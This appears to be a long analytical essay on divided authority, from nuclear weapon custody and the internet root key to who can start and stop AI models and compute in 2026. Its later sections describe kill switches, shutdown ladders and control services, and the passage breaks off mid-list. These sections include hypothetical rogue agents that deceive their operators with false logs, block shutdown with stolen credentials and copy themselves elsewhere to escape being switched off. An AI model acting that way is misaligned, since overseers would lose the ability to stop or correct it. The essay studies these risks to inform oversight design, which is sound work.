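Requiring a second key holder makes misuse a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of failure. Adding a third holder, while still requiring only two to act, then triples the chance of misuse, because three pairs could conspire instead of one, but makes failure about thirteen times less likely. Both misuse and failure are less likely under this two-of-three arrangement than with a single holder.

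The figures also fit PTI's choice of thresholds. PTI needs the crypto officers every quarter, so three-of-seven leaves a wide margin for absences. It should hardly ever need the recovery share holders, and they could help expose the master key if they conspired, so the stricter five-of-seven threshold makes sense for them.

The last column adds a common cause, such as a government that can coerce all the holders. If the common cause has probability *c*, and the chance of misuse without it is *m*, the total chance of misuse is

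*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

The second term cannot be negative, so the total cannot fall below *c*. With *c* at 0.1 per cent, going from two-of-three to five-of-seven makes independent misuse more than 100,000 times less likely, but reduces the total only from 0.13 to 0.1 per cent. To lower the total further, a designer has to reduce *c*, for example by choosing holders with different employers in different countries, or by giving them separate ways to check what they are approving. The Verisign representative provides one such check by reading out the fingerprint at a ceremony.

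IANA calculates that if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. It calls this a "binomial probability", so it assumes that one person's dishonesty does not make another's more likely. At the same 5 per cent rate, the chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about one in 270. The rest of the protection comes from the four other people, who work for PTI or ICANN. If a manager or an American court could make all four cooperate, the chance of collusion would rise to about one in 270, over 3,000 times IANA's limit.

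A single event can also make many officers unavailable at once. On the invented figures, which treat absences as independent, fewer than three of the seven officers would be available about once in 166,000 ceremonies, or once in 41,000 years at four ceremonies a year. In the system's tenth year, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling, and an eighth or ninth officer could not have travelled either. The ceremonies continued because PTI could sign keys months in advance and the officers were willing to part with their keys.

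## What made divided authority hold or fail

The internet's root key stayed in use through a pandemic because its operators could produce signatures months in advance. The armies and nuclear forces had much less time to spare. How much delay each system could tolerate helps explain which divisions of authority lasted. The cases below include British India after 1909, which united command and supply.

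| Case | Who directed | Who held custody | Who supplied | Start or only stop? | Cost in time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 1854–55 | Lord Raglan | Raglan's army | The Treasury's Commissariat, with Admiralty ships | Raglan could start; the suppliers could only stop, and did so unintentionally | Months for hay | The War Department took over the Commissariat |
| British India to 1905 | Commander-in-Chief | The army | Military Department | The Commander-in-Chief could propose; the Military Member could obstruct | Long, according to Kitchener | London abolished the Military Member's post |
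| British India, 1909–16 | Commander-in-Chief | The army | Commander-in-Chief, with the Finance Department's money | The Commander-in-Chief could start; the Finance Department could refuse money | Many weeks for a disputed peacetime request | The War Office took charge of Mesopotamia |
| US forces since 1958 | Combatant commanders | The forces assigned to them | Military departments | Commanders start on orders from above; departments can hold units back for repairs or training | Little in a crisis | Continues |
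| US warheads, 1947–67 | The president, through the military | Atomic Energy Commission, then increasingly the military | The Commission built them; the military did most of the moving and guarding | The president could start; custodians could only stop | A few hours in 1948; in theory, minutes by 1953 | The military took custody of the last weapons |
| Thor, 1958–63 | Britain and the United States | Britain had the missile, the United States the warhead | Mostly the United States | Neither could start alone; either could stop | 15 minutes with the warhead fitted, 57 hours with it at Lakenheath | Britain stood the missiles down |
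| UN missions today | Force commander, under the head of mission | Contributing states | Director of mission support and contributing states | The force commander can start; suppliers and governments can stop | Enough to matter to a casualty | Continues, with more authority in the field since 2019 |
| Air power in Bosnia, 1993–95 | The UN and NATO | NATO members | NATO members | Neither could start alone; either could stop, as could lower UN headquarters | Five days in July 1995, most of a day in August | A general took over the UN key, and a peace agreement followed |
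| Internet root key since 2010 | PTI, under ICANN | PTI, with cards in the outside officers' boxes | PTI | PTI and three officers can sign together; five absent officers can stop a ceremony | None that users notice | Continues |

How long these arrangements lasted is a poor test of whether they worked. The division of military authority in India lasted for half a century after the Crimean War without facing the great war that Kitchener thought would break it. The Atomic Energy Commission kept legal custody of some warheads for ten years after it let base commanders act as its custodians.

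### What each division was for

The Treasury wanted to limit spending, not to restrain a reckless general. It did a poor job of saving money, because the mules it hesitated over would have cost far less than the transport Parliament later had to consider. In India, financial control restricted spending too tightly, even after the war had begun. Neither group of officials had to answer for the later consequences of their savings.

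The American services and combatant commands have separate jobs so that each can specialise, and the division works if crews arrive ready for what the commanders want them to do. The crews of the destroyers based in Japan were not ready in 2017. A single chain of command might not have prevented this, because one admiral in charge of both patrols and training would still have had to choose between them.

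Some divisions of authority exist to give each government a say over its own territory, soldiers or weapons. The Thor arrangement gave Britain a real veto over a launch but no say over how long the Americans would support the missiles. The dual key in Bosnia also did much of what the UN and the troop-contributing governments wanted. It let them limit the danger to their own people, and when the Dutch minister asked for the bombing to stop, it stopped. But because the dual key was designed to limit the use of force, it could not provide the protection that the people of Srebrenica needed.

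Restraint is the hardest purpose to judge, because nobody is known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority, either while the Commission had custody or in the years since 1967, when the military has had them all. A more useful test is whether the custodian could have refused an improper request. He could have in 1950, but by 1957 the custodian on many bases was the same officer who would have made the request.

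### Being able to refuse

A holder who is supposed to refuse improper requests needs a superior other than the person making them, his own source of information, and a technical means of refusal. Few of the people in these cases had all three. Akashi, the UN envoy in Bosnia, had his own superior and his own key, but he did not hear about the first requests for air support because officers below him had turned them down. The civilian custodians of 1955 had a separate employer and a locked compartment, but most of their messages from Washington came over the military's communications. Filder, in the Crimea, had only a separate superior.

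The American officer at a Thor site came closest, because he received his own order, authenticated it himself and had a key. For a time, though, a British officer could arm the warhead by leaning on the switch.

The lack of a separate superior is much harder to make up for than a faulty switch, which an engineer can fix, or missing information, which a second telephone line can provide. Coded locks offered a way round this problem, because someone at a distant headquarters can refuse simply by withholding the code.

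### Who benefits from a deadlock

If two holders of authority disagree and nobody can overrule them, the result is whatever happens when nobody acts. With Thor, that meant no launch, which both governments could accept on almost any day. In Bosnia, it meant no bombing, which suited the Serb forces advancing on Srebrenica. At the root of the domain name system, it would eventually mean expired signatures and rejected addresses across the internet, so PTI keeps signatures in reserve and has a disaster procedure.

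Other arrangements have someone who can settle disputes between the two sides. The Secretary of Defense can do this for a service and a combatant commander, and a UN head of mission can do it for the force commander and the director of mission support. The Viceroy of India had no such power over Kitchener, who could appeal to London, and their quarrel ended with the Viceroy's resignation.

A tie-breaker also weakens the division, because whoever can overrule both sides becomes the person to persuade or deceive. For an action as dangerous as a nuclear launch, it may be better to have no tie-breaker and accept that a deadlock means no launch. But the participants need to decide beforehand what happens in a deadlock, which the governments involved in Bosnia avoided doing.

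### Supply that nobody answers for

Putting supply under the general's command does not by itself make anyone accountable for it. The armies in Mesopotamia and the Crimea both lacked someone who knew the plan early, had a deadline to meet and would face consequences for missing it.

Whoever has the duty to provide trained crews must also be able to keep a ship in port long enough to train them. The Navy's certificates in Japan lapsed even though that duty was clear.

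A duty to supply conflicts with a right to refuse. The fuel service in the imaginary missile regiment cannot promise that fuel will always arrive and also promise to withhold it from a bad war. One solution is to guarantee supply for a fixed period and require fresh consent for the next. The root key works roughly this way, since Verisign can rely on the key's signatures for a quarter, and PTI and the outside officers can refuse at the next ceremony. This is suitable only if misuse that begins just after a renewal can do limited damage before the next one, so a quarter would be far too long for missiles.

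### How readiness wore custody away

Separate custody was most likely to end when it delayed something urgent, as it did with the Commission's bombs and Thor's warheads. Moving the weapons closer to the forces saved hours in responding to a real danger, but each move also strengthened the case for the next.

Governments sometimes took control back, as the United States did in the 1960s by putting coded locks on weapons. The locks may have been acceptable because they could restore some control without sending the weapons back to a distant vault. The root key's rules have lasted since 2010 partly because signing is almost never urgent. When it became urgent in 2020, PTI relaxed the rules within weeks.

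The pattern has exceptions. In 1955, Eisenhower left the largest bombs with the Commission, although the bomber force would have needed them first. Still, a division of authority that delays urgent action by an hour seems unlikely to last beyond the first crisis in which that delay matters.

### Nine cases are not many

Nine arrangements are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are far from a random sample. They are easy to study because parliaments, auditors and historians investigated them, often after a disaster. Arrangements that worked are rarely investigated, so the sample probably includes too few of them.

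Secrecy makes the record look better than it was, because a nuclear force has every reason to hide its mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan thought American nuclear forces had been less successful at preventing accidents and unauthorised use than people believed at the time, but more successful than anyone should have expected. Milan quotes the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

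The conditions also tend to occur together. The root key has outside officers, published scripts and plenty of time, so its good record cannot show which of these matters most. Distinguishing their effects would take many more cases, including failures and uneventful successes.

### Rulers who divide their armed forces

Rulers who fear a military coup have divided their forces often enough for researchers to study the practice statistically. *Counterbalancing* means setting up a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia to stop the regular army from seizing power. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says it is crucial that these forces report to the regime independently of the military chain of command. They also need access to the places that a coup would target, so that they can physically block one.

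In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes how she studied counterbalancing for her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, recording who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. She included rulers who fell, whereas many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had saved them.

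*How to Prevent Coups d'État* finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other armed forces. It examines sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of which failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. The most important obstacle was that the other forces had reason to resist, though dividing the forces might also make it hard for plotters to coordinate. A presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to disband it. This suggests that a custodian will refuse more reliably if his organisation would lose something by giving in.

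Counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts. The risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight. It rose after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but De Bruin found no significant relationship for presidential guards or militarised police. According to The Strategy Bridge, she could not rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already have reason to expect a coup.

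A counterweight can provoke the army, as it did in Ghana. President Kwame Nkrumah had been enlarging his presidential guard and was planning a militia separate from the army. *How to Prevent Coups* (De Bruin, 2020) recounts that army officers feared he meant to abolish the army and resented losing money and recruits to other forces. They overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad. The police commissioner complained afterwards that Nkrumah's "private army" had cost over half a million pounds a year.

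A coup that meets armed resistance can also become a civil war. De Bruin compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war, and finds that an armed counterweight makes that outcome more likely.

Other researchers disagree about both of De Bruin's main results. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) used a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and found that counterbalancing does deter attempts, but the result depends on how he measured counterbalancing. According to Sudduth's review of the field, *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016), a larger paramilitary force relative to the army went with fewer attempts and fewer successes, but the number of separate military organisations had no effect. Böhmelt and Pilster's *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*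 (2015) found a U-shaped relationship, in which some division goes with fewer attempts and a great deal with more, and, according to Sudduth, no effect on whether coups succeed. Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, was "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and wanted to know how her results on coup success would change with other measures.

Austin Matthews's study of 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 gives some support to De Bruin's claim about success. Plotters who captured the leader were much more likely to win, but they were substantially less likely to capture him if he had a nearby guard independent of the regular military. The number of forces a ruler has seems to matter less than whether one of them is near him and outside the regular military's command.

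### The cost in battle

Dividing an army to prevent coups can make it worse at fighting. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) compared attackers and defenders in battles between states. The more an attacker had protected itself against coups relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defender killed. Pilster and Böhmelt attribute this to weaker leadership, less initiative and poor coordination between units. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) used a different dataset and found that regimes that guarded against coups were substantially less likely to win wars, even after allowing for regime type and material strength.

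Only some of this harm comes from dividing authority. Coup-proofing also includes purges, frequent changes of commander and promotion for loyalty, any of which could ruin an army with a single chain of command. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge explains battlefield performance by how a regime promotes officers, trains them, arranges command and manages information. Saddam Hussein's army is the standard example of one weakened by its ruler's fear of a coup, but it fought much better late in the Iran–Iraq War. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge argues that Saddam changed these practices after his view of the main threat changed, and that the army improved as a result. A ruler can apparently recover some fighting power without giving up his position, at least while he fears the foreign enemy more than his generals.

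These studies fit the American warheads imperfectly, because a presidential guard has weapons and could seize power itself, while a civilian with a locked capsule could not. The officers of the 1940s and 1950s resented the Commission's custody, but the Commission did not threaten to replace them.

### When extra guards reduce security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. Each new guard adds a risk of common-cause failure, because a single guard who works for the attackers may be enough to let them in. Guards may also make less effort when they expect others to catch what they miss, and managers who feel safer may take more risks, such as keeping more dangerous material on the site.

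Invented figures show how the first effect works. Suppose an honest guard misses an intruder 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and each guard has a 0.2 per cent chance of being a traitor who can open the door alone. An attack succeeds if there is at least one traitor or if every guard misses it. With *n* guards, its chance of success is

1 − 0.998ⁿ + 0.998ⁿ × 0.1ⁿ

This is about 10.2 per cent with one guard, 1.4 per cent with two and 0.7 per cent with three. It rises to 0.8 per cent with four, because the fourth guard adds more risk of treachery than his watching removes, and ten guards are worse than two.

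The benefit can disappear much sooner if each party makes less effort because it relies on the other. If two guards each miss 30 per cent of intruders instead of 10, 9 per cent get past both, almost as many as would get past one attentive guard. The Treasury made a similar mistake in 1854 when it assumed that the Admiralty had shipped the hay.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. The simulation can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how many traitors there are at a real plant.

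Sagan's argument applies to guards who can each open the door alone, but a designer can require two people to open it. A lone traitor could then do no more harm than a guard who fails to raise the alarm. With the same invented figures and four guards, an attack would succeed only about 0.013 per cent of the time, roughly one-sixtieth as often as before. Recruiting the guards through different employers would make it harder to corrupt them together. To keep them attentive, a manager can give each a separate task and check it, so that nobody can assume a colleague has done it.

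Tests can show whether the guards are as independent as the designer intended. A practice alert in 1955 exposed delays in releasing American warheads, and RAF crews informally tested the Thor keys by looking for ways round them. At a nuclear plant, a mock attack could include a guard secretly told to help the attackers.

A few successful tests are only limited evidence that divided authority will hold. If thirty mock attacks all fail, the true chance that an attack succeeds could still be almost 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 mock attacks without a success. Tests are therefore better at finding an obvious shared weakness, such as a single telephone line for all the guards, than at ruling out a rare one.

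## Who directs AI models and who runs their computers in 2026

At least five kinds of organisation have some power over a leading AI model. The developer trains the model and sets the rules for its use, and customers give it tasks. A cloud company often owns the computers, a utility supplies their electricity, and governments can order or forbid some uses. The model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and whoever can copy and run them can use the model. Running them takes *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The *compute administrator* is whoever allocates and maintains the computers and can switch them off.

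### Who can start, stop, see or copy

Suppose a hospital uses Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to answer patients' emails. The hospital writes the instructions and connects the model to its mailbox. The result is an *agent*, a program that uses a model to take actions. Each email goes to a data centre, perhaps one of Amazon's, where servers run Claude to produce a reply. The hospital can stop the agent at any time. Anthropic can retrain Claude, which the hospital cannot do, and can close the hospital's account. Amazon could turn off the servers, and the electricity utility could cut power to the data centre.

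| Who | Can start | Can stop | Can see or copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | New versions of the model, and any task it wants to run itself | A customer's account, or the model wherever the developer controls the software | Has the weights, and sees customers' requests as far as its terms allow |
| Customer | Tasks and agents | Its own tasks and agents | Sees its own requests and the answers |
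| Cloud company | Servers, but not the developer's model unless it breaks the contract | Servers, network connections and accounts | Sees how much capacity a customer uses, and might be able to copy weights if encryption does not prevent it |
| Utility | Nothing | Power from the grid | Sees electricity use |
| Government | Tasks, if it is also a customer | Uses that it can lawfully forbid, if someone carries out the order | Whatever it can demand by law or contract |

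A developer has much less power to stop a model if other people have the weights. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with enough compute can then run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. A developer can also license its weights to a company that runs them on other machines, and may then be able to stop the model only by enforcing the contract.

Some companies have more than one of these roles. SpaceXAI develops the Grok models and rents spare computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. It has the machines and skill to run a model like Claude, and lacks only the weights and the right to use them.

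### Ninety days' notice

Anthropic and SpaceX signed their first compute agreements in May 2026. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and says either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Anthropic's own prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic also agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. The blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in all (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments and can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions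 in compute*).

A supplier could use 90 days' notice to pressure Anthropic in a policy dispute, because Anthropic would struggle to replace so much compute in three months. But 90 days is too long to wait when an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, so the supplier also needs the power to suspend service at once. Amazon's standard cloud terms have long allowed it to suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk, though a customer of Anthropic's size negotiates its own terms.

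Having several suppliers also protects Anthropic from any one of them. Any one of the four offices in the imaginary missile regiment could stop a launch, but if Anthropic can move a job between three cloud companies, the job stops only if all three refuse. A supplier that refused alone would give up its fees and might not prevent anything.

According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares until enough of them leave. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold the company to its public mission.

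### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for the unit but continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

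The Israeli military had denied in August that Microsoft stored or processed data for it. Israeli officials later said the cut-off had done no operational harm. This is plausible, since, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first articles and planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft had its own management and the technical means to refuse, but it did not know what the unit was doing. It said its review had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's content. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. A hospital can rely on those commitments to keep Microsoft from reading its patients' files, but they also make it hard for Microsoft to notice when a customer breaks the rules.

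### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had a dispute with its own government over how the military could use Claude. Claude was already running on classified American military systems when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for new terms that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The company rejected the demand in February 2026, according to a timeline in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

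In March Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that this let the government prohibit its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, made its case in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that most of the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers. He argued that a product was a risk if those developers could not use it for what the department needed. His list of forbidden uses is broader than the two over which the talks broke down.

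Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the law for hostile actors, and that the department punished the company for speaking publicly about AI safety. In a court filing of 13 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says an appeals court's September ruling for the department gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no bad motive. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice or the chance to respond that the law requires.

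The courts have split on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as retaliation for protected speech. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The appeals court's reasoning matters for any developer whose model someone else runs. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of its model, after deployment, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited the model's past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had later resolved. Every developer trains its own models and most can update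 them, so a hostile official could say much the same about any of Anthropic's competitors. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer and communications trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors.

Anthropic's refusal restricted the military only briefly. The department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a CNBC report. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer depend on one provider (Fortune, 2026). DW reports that the department has signed new or expanded contracts with many of the industry's biggest companies.

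Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business.

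Unit 8200 could only take its data elsewhere, but the American government could also punish the supplier. A company that refuses a government therefore needs courts that will protect it. So far, Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another.

### A ban that the developer carried out

In June 2026 the American government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Mythos and Fable. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the government feared that people might use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other computer systems. Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning.

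Anthropic obeyed the order, so no official had to find a server or cut a cable. Far more people lost access than the order named, including users at American hospitals and banks, because Anthropic had no system for checking nationality.

### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers published on 12 November, offers a way to choose a narrower measure. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) wrote it at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

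The CSET scheme sorts the ways of interrupting an AI system into *levels*, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have technical control at that level and can carry out an order to interrupt the system. An owner need not be the company that developed the model. Owners can take narrow or broad *actions* at each level. On a network, an owner could block one internet address or disconnect many, and in a data centre it could disconnect a single chip or the whole building.

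Different incidents call for different switches. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can restrict the account, or someone can block the criminal's address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures by different owners at once. Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever gives the order needs to know:

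- where the incident is coming from
- which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption
- who owns that action and how to reach them
- how to check that it worked

If the hospital's agent began emailing patients' records to strangers, the hospital could disconnect the mailbox. If the hospital did not answer the phone, Anthropic could close the hospital's account. Turning off the data centre would also stop the agent, but it would cut off every other customer there. The scheme makes it easier to find the right person, but it does not require anyone to act or give any official the authority to make them.

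The owner closest to the incident may also be unprepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which conducted the survey, sells security software and so has an interest in such findings.

Cutting off an AI agent's access to a model may not stop the agent. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen describes the *harness*, the software that gives a model memory and connects it to tools. If OpenAI cut off a harness, the harness could send its next request to Anthropic, or to a model in China. Nguyen thinks the only guaranteed way to stop it would be to shut down the whole internet. That seems too strong for most incidents, since a harness also needs a machine to run on and working passwords. But cancelling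 one account does not stop a harness that has others.

Stopping an agent also doesn't prevent all the effects of what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction, which another system may still carry out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the computers running their models.

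### Why nobody can quickly cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that American authorities could not cut off a rogue AI's electricity both quickly and lawfully. It places this step last on a ladder of six responses.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
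| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force others to cut the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and landlords of shared data centres | One missed connection is enough to keep it online, and the legal powers are poorly suited or untested |
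| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer cannot help because the licence gave it no control over the agent or the machines.

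If the companies involved will not act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The rules are also based on the assumption that what happens inside a building mostly affects people nearby. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent could copy itself to another site in the meantime.

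Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so an agent can run at many smaller and less conspicuous sites. Even then, cutting the building's grid power might not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a July 2026 heatwave, so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning.

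The utility's veto may weaken further. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) cites a count of 46 planned data centres, with about 30 per cent of planned American capacity, that intend to supply their own electricity. If the operator also owns the power station, it no longer depends on a separate supplier that could refuse to serve it.

The six responses are also less independent than they look. A capable system could deceive the people watching it, persuade a manager to wait and use stolen passwords to block a shutdown command. That would be a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Colgan and colleagues observe that an adversarial system would try to bring about all these failures together.

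The legal gap that Colgan and colleagues identify matters when the operator refuses to act or can't be reached, and the danger is serious but not yet obvious to everyone. A willing operator can already shut down its own building, and *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND as saying that stopping a system at one site could be "trivially easy". In an extreme emergency, officials might ignore the law. Colgan and colleagues also concede that unplugging one site is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order.

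### The bills and California's order

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when necessary. The developer would carry it out by disabling or slowing the system. An authority outside the company would therefore decide on a shutdown, but the company would keep the technical means to carry it out.

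A House bill called the AI Emergency Button Act followed on 24 September. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes the Senate proposal as a button to make shutdowns easier, and leaves open whether a software supplier or its customer should press it when the AI is part of the customer's own systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards for controlling agents, but would give nobody the power to order a shutdown. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill-switch measures as proposals.

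In an executive order of 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom told a panel of experts to study emergency shut-offs for the most advanced models, along with independent checks that they work. The panel will advise on who should decide to shut a model down and who should carry out the decision, but the order does not create a shutdown power. Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches about two years earlier. When he issued the order, he blamed the federal government for failing to oversee the industry.

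Other governments have been more reluctant. Britain rejected a kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill, arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by a software company executive.

The AI Kill Switch Act would have helped in June, when the government wanted to stop a model that Anthropic ran itself. It would do much less in the Brown example, where a customer runs the agent and the developer has no way to reach it. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Independent tests like those California's panel is considering would expose part of this problem if they included a case in which the developer cannot help.

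### Suppliers who never agreed to be guards

Today's division of power over AI models arose almost entirely from commerce. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and SpaceXAI because it needs more than it has. The published terms of these deals cover capacity, fees and notice, and they don't make either supplier responsible for judging what Claude does. The suppliers, including the utility that sells the electricity, want their customers to succeed, as the Treasury's Commissariat did when it supplied the British army in the Crimea.

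The limits on use in Microsoft's and Anthropic's terms are an exception, because both companies wrote them to restrain customers. But each company can rewrite its terms, and a customer who dislikes them can often go elsewhere. The June export-control order was also a deliberate check, though the government used rules meant for goods crossing a border.

A cloud company already has its own management and can shut off a customer's computing. But it could be relied on to refuse an improper use only if it knew what the model was doing, had a duty to act on that knowledge, and could afford to lose the customer. For SpaceXAI, losing the customer would mean giving up about $3.1 billion a month.

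## Technical means of dividing authority over AI models and compute

A cloud company such as SpaceXAI can stop a model by turning off its servers, but that also stops every other job on them. OpenAI's *Control Room* (9 November 2026) describes a more selective switch for the company's own research, a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model and can stop any one of them within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

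### Permission for every request

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI is training a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The researcher owns and runs the code for the job. The model itself runs in an *inference engine*, and the job has to ask the engine for output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the steps:

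1. The job registers with Control Room under an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do, and receives an ID.
2. The job sends this ID to an inference engine whenever it wants output.
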